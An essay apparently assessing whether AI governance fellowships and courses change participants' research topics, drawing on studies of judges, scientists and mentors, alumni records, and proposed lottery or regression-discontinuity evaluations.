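The judges seem to have learned economics, not just a more scholarly style. Their opinions did not become more like law journal articles or use more statistical language. Before 1987, when these ideas were newer to most judges, the effect on economics language was larger, at about half a standard deviation.

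The ranges are wide partly because the main estimates use far less data than the full collection. The collection has about 200,000 appeals cases and a million criminal sentences, but the short-term estimate for language uses 5,267 observations and the one for expert-coded economics cases uses 800.

The estimated 16-point increase in votes against agencies is also doubtful in size. In the full sample, judges voted against the agencies 87% of the time, which leaves room for an increase of only 13 points. The judges used for the estimate may have started from a lower rate, but the estimate is better evidence that votes against agencies rose than of how much they rose.

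Ash and colleagues also calculated a persuasion rate, meaning the share of people who change their behaviour out of those who would not otherwise have behaved that way. Before the course, 46% of attendees' votes in economics cases were conservative. The 5-point increase was about 9% of the remaining 54%, and this is the persuasion rate. They also suggested that the course could explain a tenth of the judiciary's 20-point shift to the right, because 40% of judges attended and 40% of 5 points is 2 points. Both calculations rest on the 5-point estimate in the table, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

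### Reasons to doubt the judges' results

The most serious objection is that, in three of the four main versions of the analysis, judges' votes against the agencies were already shifting before they attended the course. Some judges may have signed up because they were already turning against regulation. The earlier shift disappears under several reasonable adjustments, such as allowing each judge a separate trend, but Ash and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out this explanation.

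The results for language and for votes against agencies also hold only when each judge gets equal weight in each year, not when courts and years with more cases count for more. The prison result holds under either weighting, and also when judges who never attended are added. It is surprising, though, because criminal law was not a focus of the curriculum. The judges may have learned a general lesson about deterrence and applied it to sentencing themselves, which would mean that a course can affect decisions on subjects it hardly teaches.

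The increase in prison sentences was 8 points for non-drug crimes and 5 for drug crimes, and only the larger figure was statistically significant. Ash and colleagues connect the difference to Friedman, who used to open his lectures with the case for legalising recreational drugs. The 3-point gap is well within the uncertainty of the two estimates, so it provides little support for that explanation.

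Two findings from earlier versions of the study no longer appear in the abstract of the published article, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) in the Quarterly Journal of Economics. The first, in Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017), was that judges picked up economics language from colleagues who had taken the course. For example, Irving Kaufman had not attended, but he wrote several paragraphs explaining marginal cost in a 1981 case against AT&T, and another judge on his panel had attended in 1979. The final analysis, however, found little evidence of such an effect across the courts. The second finding, in another working paper version, was that the course led to more lenient antitrust rulings. The later antitrust estimates were mostly too imprecise to support a conclusion, and the short-term sample had only about 100 cases.

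This method is not suited to measuring effects decades later, because once Judge B attends in 1984, B can no longer show what A would have done without the course. The effect on language fades to almost nothing when all years are included. Attendees may have forgotten what they learned, but it is at least as likely that other judges caught up, since law schools were teaching economics by then and later attendees took the same course. The effect on votes against agencies did not fade this way.

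After the judges went home, the Center mailed them material and invited them to further events, and some went on to advanced courses. Republican appointees who attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. The estimates therefore combine the effects of the course with those of any later contact.

### Scientists who learn to patent

After a doctorate, many scientists spend several years as postdoctoral researchers in another scientist's laboratory. In *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017) asked whether biomedical scientists pick up the habit of patenting from their postdoctoral advisers. Trainees choose their advisers, so a trainee and an adviser may already be alike when they start working together. For example, someone who already hopes to found a company may look for an adviser who has founded one.

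Liu and colleagues argue that people usually choose each other based on the few things that matter most for the relationship, and that the other person's remaining characteristics come with that choice. A postdoctoral researcher may choose a laboratory for its research subject and location without considering whether the adviser patents. If so, whether the adviser patents is close to random after controlling for subject and location. They support this argument with scientists' own accounts of how they found their advisers.

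They also used a statistical method that gives more weight to trainees whose adviser was an unlikely match. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 trainees work in a field with obvious commercial uses and 100 in a field without them:

| Field | Adviser | Trainees | Share who later patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Patents | 80 | 50% |
| Commercial | Does not patent | 20 | 40% |
| Less commercial | Patents | 20 | 20% |
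| Less commercial | Does not patent | 80 | 10% |

Of the 100 trainees with patenting advisers, 44 later patent, compared with 16 of the 100 with other advisers. Most of this 28-point gap arises because patenting advisers are concentrated in the commercial field. The method adjusts for this by weighting each trainee by one divided by the probability of having the kind of adviser they had. The 20 trainees in the commercial field whose advisers did not patent had a 20% chance of that match, so each counts as five people. After weighting, both groups have the same mix of fields, and the patenting rates are 35% and 25%, a gap of 10 points.

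Weighting can only correct for differences that researchers have measured, so Liu and colleagues also used instrumental variables. This method relies on a factor that affects which adviser a trainee gets but doesn't otherwise affect whether the trainee patents. With both methods, they found that young scientists took on their advisers' orientation towards commercial science, as shown by their patenting.

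An ambitious trainee may still have been drawn to an adviser's companies and not said so when later explaining the choice. No test can fully establish that an instrument has no other effect. It is also unclear whether the trainees came to see patenting as a normal part of science or simply left with a half-finished invention and a patent lawyer's contact details.

### A mentor assigned at random

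A randomised experiment avoids most of these doubts about selection. In *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang studied an entrepreneurship class that randomly assigned students to mentors who were or were not entrepreneurs. Students with entrepreneur mentors were more likely to go into entrepreneurial careers, including by joining young companies. The effect was strongest among students whose parents were not entrepreneurs.

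Mentoring in a single class is much more like a three-month fellowship than postdoctoral advising is. If the same pattern holds in AI governance, mentors would matter most for people who arrive knowing little about the field. Fellowships that prefer applicants with a developed view of AI risk would then be choosing people whom a mentor is less likely to change. But the students in this class had signed up to study entrepreneurship, so they were probably already open to it.

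### From courtrooms and laboratories to AI governance

Length is not the main obstacle to comparing Manne's course with BlueDot's. Manne's would come to 72 hours, assuming twelve days of classes at six hours a day. BlueDot's 2023 and late 2026 courses took roughly 30 to 40 hours, excluding the 2023 project. A full-time fellowship of 12 weeks lasts around 480 hours, far more than the judges' course but far less than a scientist spends in an adviser's laboratory.

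A bigger difference is that judges have to take the cases the court assigns, while governance fellows choose which questions to study. The Manne study looked at how judges answered the questions they were given. Its results suggest that a short course could change how a fellow approaches export controls, for example by making them think first about catastrophic risk. They offer little evidence about whether the fellow would otherwise have studied welfare algorithms.

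Federal judges also hold their posts for life, and nobody could withhold their salaries for ignoring economics, so later funding is a poor explanation for the changes. Promotion is a partial exception, since district judges who attended seem to have been more likely to rise to a higher court under Republican presidents. Governance fellows usually need a job within months, so they may change more than the judges did, but employers' influence could explain part of that change. Age could also matter, because the judges had decades of legal experience, while students may be easier to influence or may simply change their minds more often.

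The study of scientists seems more relevant to supervision, but its method is harder to apply to research topics. Liu and colleagues could treat advisers' patenting as accidental because trainees had chosen advisers mainly for other reasons. In a governance fellowship, fellows and supervisors are often matched by topic, so they may share it from the start. The method would work better for choices that nobody considers when making the match, such as whether a fellow later writes for officials or for academic journals, or takes a job at an AI company.

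It might also work for narrower choices within a topic. A fellow could arrive wanting to study computing hardware in general and leave specializing in treaty verification because their supervisor worked on that. GovAI's fellows often have a supervisor before they settle on a proposal, so some of these choices may still be open when supervision starts.

The study of judges is evidence that a few weeks of teaching can influence experienced professionals. Neither that study nor the one of scientists gives more than a little support to the claim that an eight-week course determines what people study for the rest of their careers, because the judges did not choose their subjects and the scientists trained for years.

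BlueDot could run its own version of the Manne comparison. It would accept more people than it had room for, randomly assign them to start in January or June, and ask everyone in May which problem they would most like to work on. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether the course had changed participants' interests within a few months. The comparison would end once the second group took the course, so measuring lasting effects would require making that group wait for years.

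## What alumni records show about later research choices

BlueDot and similar programmes do not seem to have published a comparison like that. Thomas-Walters, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes that train people for AI safety, including BlueDot, ERA and Horizon. She looked for any comparison group, such as a follow-up of rejected applicants, and found none. Only two programmes gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had decided before a cohort began how it would measure success. GovAI, which she did not audit, also gives no comparison group with its figures.

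Programmes publish where their alumni work. This helps applicants and funders, but an employer's name is poor evidence of what someone studies. GovAI alone has researchers working on bioterrorism, the cost of data centres and the effects of AI on jobs.

### 647 profiles from LinkedIn

Christopher Clay compiled the largest collection of these records. For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, he went through the LinkedIn profiles of past and current participants in nine fellowships. He chose fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job, and called the selection somewhat arbitrary. The nine include both technical and governance programmes.

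Clay found 647 alumni, which he estimated was between a third and a half of the total. His count leaves out anyone who had not listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. One reader pointed out that MATS claimed 446 alumni while Clay had found 218, and suspected that people who had left AI safety were less likely to mention the fellowship.

The table gives Clay's figures for all nine fellowships combined, for MATS, and for five fellowships that train people in governance or policy. Talos is one of the fellowships that focus on placing people in jobs.

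| Fellowship | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after | Another fellowship before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) | 139 (21.5%) |
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) | 45 (20.6%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) | 24 (20.3%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) | 25 (29.8%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) | 17 (25.4%) |
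| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) | 20 (32.3%) |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 | 4 (33.3%) |

The figures of 29.8% for ERA and 32.3% for Talos include alumni who attended another fellowship either before or after the program. About a fifth of each group attended one afterward, which is nearly twice the average.

Clay also counted direct moves between programmes, in either direction, and found 13 between GovAI and ERA, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos. The IAPS figure is hard to reconcile with the table, in which only four IAPS alumni had attended any other fellowship. He may have counted the moves from a different set of profiles.

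Moves like these make it hard to credit any one programme with a fellow's topic. The same reader wondered how many people take a second fellowship mainly for the money, in which case their second topic might depend on which programme would fund them.

Clay was surprised that only 12.4% of fellows had attended an earlier fellowship, and took this to mean that most come from outside the usual sequence of programmes. But he noted that people are less likely to list less competitive programmes on LinkedIn. A reading group or short online course may not appear on a profile, so many of these fellows could have come across the field's standard questions before they applied.

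### How many stayed in AI safety

Clay's best-known figure is that about 80% of the alumni now work in AI safety. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who counted, and he described it as "directional".

The missing profiles could change the result considerably. If the 647 people are half of all alumni, and 80% of them (about 518) work in AI safety, the true share could be from 40%, if none of the missing alumni do, to 90%, if all of them do. If the 647 are only a third of all alumni, the range is 27% to 93%. Neither extreme is likely, but the true share is probably below 80% if people who leave the field also stop mentioning the fellowship.

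Even an exact figure for how many fellows stayed in "AI safety" would not show whether they had kept their research topics, because the term covers so much. A fellow who began with treaties and now studies the inner workings of language models would count as having stayed, as would one who now organises conferences. Someone who left a think tank to study police use of facial recognition at a university might count as having left, despite still working on AI governance.

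### What programmes report about themselves

GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after the fellowship. Most of the rest are in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, and GovAI counts broader AI safety work as another field. This narrower definition may explain why GovAI's figure is lower than Clay's. GovAI does not say how many people the percentage is based on, and its annual report has two totals for the 2025 fellows, 74 in the director's note and 81 in the section on training.

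GovAI has built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, which it plans to use to improve its outreach, selection and career support. Adding the topics of each person's publications would show how often alumni switch research areas.

ERA is unusual in making a claim about research topics. It says its fellows pursue research directions that "persist long beyond their time at ERA", but gives no figures. From more than 200 former fellows, it names 27 who work on reducing risks from frontier AI, including four at GovAI, three at the UK's AI Security Institute and one at Coefficient Giving. ERA chose these people because they work on those risks, so the list cannot show how many others do something else.

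ERA also publishes 12 short, anonymous testimonials. One fellow from 2023 thought it "highly likely" that they would not have their current job without the fellowship, and another from 2024 valued the chance to try a new research area. The testimonials are presumably sincere, but ERA had no reason to publish one from a fellow who left the field. ERA was more cautious in 2023, when it wrote that a similar account of its alumni's work was not meant as proof of impact. It was conducting a separate evaluation, which it said it might publish.

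BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. Thomas-Walters objected that BlueDot did not define an impactful role, say how many graduates it had counted or explain its method. BlueDot also claims more than 10,000 alumni, and says that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, so either BlueDot has trained a large share of the field, or the 25% includes many jobs outside it or covers only some of the courses.

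### BlueDot's 2022 cohort

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* analyzes one cohort in much more detail, but those participants took the technical course on AI alignment, not the governance course. It can therefore provide some evidence about who enters the wider field of AI safety, but none about which governance questions people choose.

BlueDot received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. It estimated from their application forms that 18 of them already worked on AI safety. It later looked each person up online and sent the alumni a survey in January 2024. It found that 123 were by then working on AI safety more or less full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37% of the cohort, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

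That leaves 105 people who had entered the field since applying. Of these, 85, or about four in five, had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot claims to have helped them find suitable jobs sooner and do better work in them, but their interest in the field came before the course.

The other 20 had been planning a different career or had no plan. BlueDot judged them by their original plans, later actions and survey answers. It first says that most of the 20 would not be in AI safety without the course, but it counts all 20 in its conclusion. Even if none of them would be in AI safety without the course, they are only 6% of the people who received offers. The course could still be good value, since at roughly £440 a student the whole cohort cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20.

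ChatGPT came out between the applications and the survey, so some of the 20 might have changed careers because of the news and still credited the course they took that year. BlueDot could have checked this by looking up the 108 applicants it rejected, using the same public profiles. If those with no earlier interest had also moved into AI safety at about the same rate, the course would deserve little of the credit. The rejected applicants were probably weaker candidates on average, so the comparison would have favoured BlueDot.

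BlueDot also admitted that in 2022 it had "no idea" whether people were doing the readings or who attended each session. It now tracks both. Someone could use the newer records to check whether participants who finished the readings changed their plans more than those who didn't, though keen people are more likely to finish the readings and to change their plans.

### Asking people what influenced them

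In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing, or interested in, the work that longtermists consider most important. It asked in several ways what had mattered in each respondent's "journey towards longtermist priority work". According to Eli Rose, who conducted the survey, respondents also answered many questions about their life stories and about particular organisations.

The survey took respondents much longer than an ordinary questionnaire and had about a tenth as many respondents as that year's general survey of effective altruists. Rose invited mostly people whom the funder or its advisers knew and expected to have unusually valuable careers, and he concentrated on those likely to have been influenced recently. A student who enjoyed a reading group in 2019 and then became a tax lawyer would probably not have been invited. The survey is therefore a good way to learn which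 programmes successful people remember, but it would miss most of the people those programmes did not affect.

It also asked how people came to longtermist work in general. Someone might credit a reading group with bringing them to that work but have chosen to study computer chips for an unrelated reason, such as a degree in engineering.

Another problem is that people can easily recall a fellowship with a name, a start date and a group of friends, but find it harder to notice the slow influence of an employer or the news. *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, by an Open Philanthropy employee, largely credits a three-month programme with the writer's start in the field. The writer may be right, but can't know what they would have done otherwise. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's courses, saw the same difficulty. In a 2024 remark that Thomas-Walters quotes, he said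 that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic".

### Four former fellows

Following individual alumni takes longer than counting their employers, but it can show whether they kept working on a topic after the fellowship. Each of the four people below has a biography, published by a fellowship programme or an employer, that lists a fellowship project and what they did next.

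| Fellow | Fellowship project | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claire Dennis, ERA 2023 | The United Nations' role in governing AI | A paper on international AI governance, then GovAI, then AI governance at Microsoft |
| Rida Fayyaz, IAPS 2024 | Safeguards for AI agents | Programme manager in responsible AI at Microsoft |
| Vinay Hiremath, IAPS 2024 | Auditing how people use AI | A position at GovAI |
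| Nicole Wong, Pivotal | Chinese AI governance and catastrophic risk | Helps to run GovAI's seasonal fellowships |

Dennis is the clearest example of someone who kept working on the same topic, at least for a while. At ERA she co-wrote a report on how the UN could help govern large general-purpose models, and she later co-wrote a paper on international governance frameworks. ERA says she then led the International Report on AI Safety while at GovAI. Her job at Microsoft may involve quite different questions.

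She describes ERA as a turning point. But before the fellowship she had studied climate change and AI policy at Princeton, represented the university at the UN climate conference COP27, and been a policy fellow at the Responsible AI Institute. ERA may have let her combine her existing interests in the UN and AI policy.

Fayyaz managed technical projects at companies including Tesla and Apple before joining IAPS, where the fellowship project included a classification of safeguards for AI agents. IAPS lists Fayyaz's new job as senior technical programme manager at Microsoft, which seems closer to that earlier career than to the research. Hiremath, a former software engineer, developed a framework for monitoring AI use while respecting users' privacy. He stayed in the field when he moved to GovAI, but people there study many subjects.

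Wong has worked on the widest range of topics. According to GovAI's *Nicole Wong* page, she has also worked on AI infrastructure, the safety of children and young people, and rules for AI agents. Some of that work may have come before her fellowship. Child safety had no reading of its own in BlueDot's 2023 course, so she was not confined to the usual questions. She now supports other people's research and may influence their choice of topics more than any syllabus does.

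One of the four kept working on the same topic for some time after the fellowship. Wong has broader interests than her project suggests, and the other two have jobs that may or may not involve their old topics. Four people are far too few to estimate how often fellows keep their topics, and organisations tend to publish biographies of people whose careers reflect well on them.

A better study would take everyone in an early cohort, such as GovAI's 12 fellows from 2022, including any who had left the field. The researcher would collect each person's publications from two years before the fellowship to four years after it and ask someone who did not know the study's purpose to sort them by topic. Without the earlier publications, the researcher could wrongly credit the programme with a fellow's interest in chips when the fellow was already writing about them before it began.

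### How selection can look like training

The pattern can be strong even when training has no effect. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme, and 300 of them already want to study risks from frontier AI. The programme admits 50 people, 40 of them from those 300. Afterwards everyone, admitted or not, studies what they had planned to.

| | Already wanted to study frontier risks | Wanted to study something else | Share who later study frontier risks |
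|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Rejected | 260 | 690 | 27% |

Fellows were almost three times as likely as rejected applicants to study frontier risks, but the programme did not change anyone's mind. It would therefore be wrong to credit the programme with the difference or to accuse it of indoctrination.

If the programme leads five of the ten fellows who had other plans to switch to frontier risks, the share of fellows choosing that topic rises to 90%, and the gap with the rejected applicants grows to about 63 percentage points. Training accounts for only 10 of those points, because the other 53 already existed when the programme sent out its offers.

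Changes can also cancel out. If five of those ten switch to frontier risks while five of the other 40 lose interest in them, the total is still 80%, and a count made only at the end would not show that ten people had changed topic.

Real programmes probably differ from the example in both directions, but BlueDot's 2022 applicants suggest that selection is large. The MATS alumni survey hints at the same thing, since 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argued that people this motivated were the most likely to have entered the field anyway, and that the programme might be attributing the effects of its selection to its training. Her argument is persuasive about whether people enter the field but weaker about what they study once there, because someone can be determined to work on AI safety without knowing which problem to choose.

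### Studies that could separate the two

The cheapest study would ask all applicants, including those the programme rejected, which question they most wanted to work on, then ask them again a year or two later. In the invented example, this would show that nobody had changed their preferred question. But applicants may name the topic they think the selectors want. An outside researcher could ask them separately and promise to keep their answers private until the programme had made its decisions.

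Thomas-Walters proposed a study using regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff. If a programme scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70, people who score 71 are probably very similar to people who score 69 in both interests and ability. If selectors give points for an interest in frontier risks, that interest will become more common as scores rise, but it should not jump between 69 and 71. If the share who later study frontier risks does jump there, the programme is the likely reason.

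This works best when small differences in scores are mostly luck, and she cites some evidence that they are. A senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later revisited those ratings. The average change was only 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points. An applicant who scored one point below the cutoff might easily have scored one point above it if the selectors had known more.

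Thomas-Walters suggested using existing application scores and checking who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months later, with publications as a second measure. Public profiles would supply most of the information. Applicants gave their data for a different purpose, so a programme would need their consent or another lawful basis to use it. It would also need to record research topics to learn about research choices, since people with the same job title can study very different things.

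Small samples are a serious limitation. With 50 people on each side of the line, about 60% of whom study frontier risks, the margin of error on the difference would be around 19 percentage points. A programme could change the topics of a tenth of its fellows and no one could detect it. With 500 people on each side, the margin falls to about six points, so Thomas-Walters recommended combining data from several programmes.

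Combining programmes makes it easier to see that someone who narrowly misses a place at GovAI may join ERA instead and read much the same material with similar people. Comparing that person with a GovAI fellow would understate the effect of training. The researcher would have to record which rejected applicants found a place elsewhere, but dropping them would bias the comparison, because they are probably more determined than the other rejected applicants. The results would also apply mainly to applicants near the admission cutoff, and a programme might affect its strongest fellows differently.

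A lottery would give more convincing evidence. If selectors had 200 finalists whom they could not confidently rank, they could choose 100 at random, and those chosen and those not chosen would have similar interests on average. When a reader suggested something like this for MATS, Ryan Kidd, who works there, replied that time was short and that admitting even slightly weaker fellows could be a serious loss. This concern is reasonable if selectors can tell which finalists are stronger. Thomas-Walters's method avoids it because the programme would not have to change whom it admits.

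Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had never published the results, so the funder may know more about these programmes than is public. Kidd considered the funder well qualified to evaluate them, but other readers wanted an independent evaluator.

Neither the admission line nor a lottery can show which part of a programme changed people. To isolate the effect of supervision, a programme could find two suitable supervisors for each fellow and pick one at random, much as the entrepreneurship class did with its mentors.

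### Jobs and grants after the training

Even if a good study found that admission changed what people studied, the reason might be the jobs that followed. A fellow with no strong preference might meet someone from the AI Security Institute, take a job there and spend three years testing models. This would be a training effect, because they would have studied something else without the fellowship, but the readings and the supervisor may have had little to do with it.

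Employers seem to value these programmes. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* reports answers from 38 people who ran leading organisations working on "making AGI go well". Asked how newcomers could prepare for a job, several named the same programmes, with BlueDot's courses first, followed by Talos, MATS, GovAI and ERA. Employers who trust these programmes will meet many of their graduates and will mostly be hiring for work on advanced AI, so a graduate who would rather study welfare algorithms has to turn down some of the easiest jobs to get.

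Grants can have the same effect without a course. *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, December 2023) described hypothetical people Hazell was excited about Open Philanthropy supporting. The funder's programme could pay for graduate study, unpaid internships, online courses or a period of exploring a new career. A person deciding what to learn next could read the descriptions, choose a subject that fitted one of them and apply. If that person later publishes on the subject, the funder has influenced the choice, even if the person never joined a reading group.

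Thomas-Walters also argued that a job placement makes the field larger only if the person would not have entered it anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the post. She cited Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programmes in 2026, and Żurek's view that the field is short of senior mentors and experienced managers. If Żurek is right, there may be plenty of junior researchers for each post.

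A think tank with a grant for two researchers on chip exports will fill both posts, whichever fellows it hires. A course might have persuaded both researchers to care about chips, but if it had not, the think tank would have hired two others. Training could therefore have a large effect on individuals but very little on how much research the field produces on each question. It would matter more for work that nobody has advertised, such as starting a new organisation or writing a proposal that a funder had not thought of.

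The two explanations are connected, because some trainees later choose what to fund. One of ERA's listed alumni works at Coefficient Giving, and Wong helps run GovAI's fellowships. If people like them learned in training which questions matter, they can pass that view on through grants and admissions, and its influence on everyone who comes after them will look like an effect of funding.

Following people as they change jobs would help separate these influences. A researcher could check whether former fellows who moved to an employer outside the network kept publishing on their old topic without being paid to. Graduate students are also useful to study because many can choose their own research questions. One respondent to the *MATS alumni impact analysis* was a first-year graduate student at Oxford continuing research begun at MATS. That is one person from a technical programme, who may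 have chosen the university because it suited the research. GovAI says that many of its alumni who are not in longer-term governance roles are in graduate education, so it could identify students to ask.
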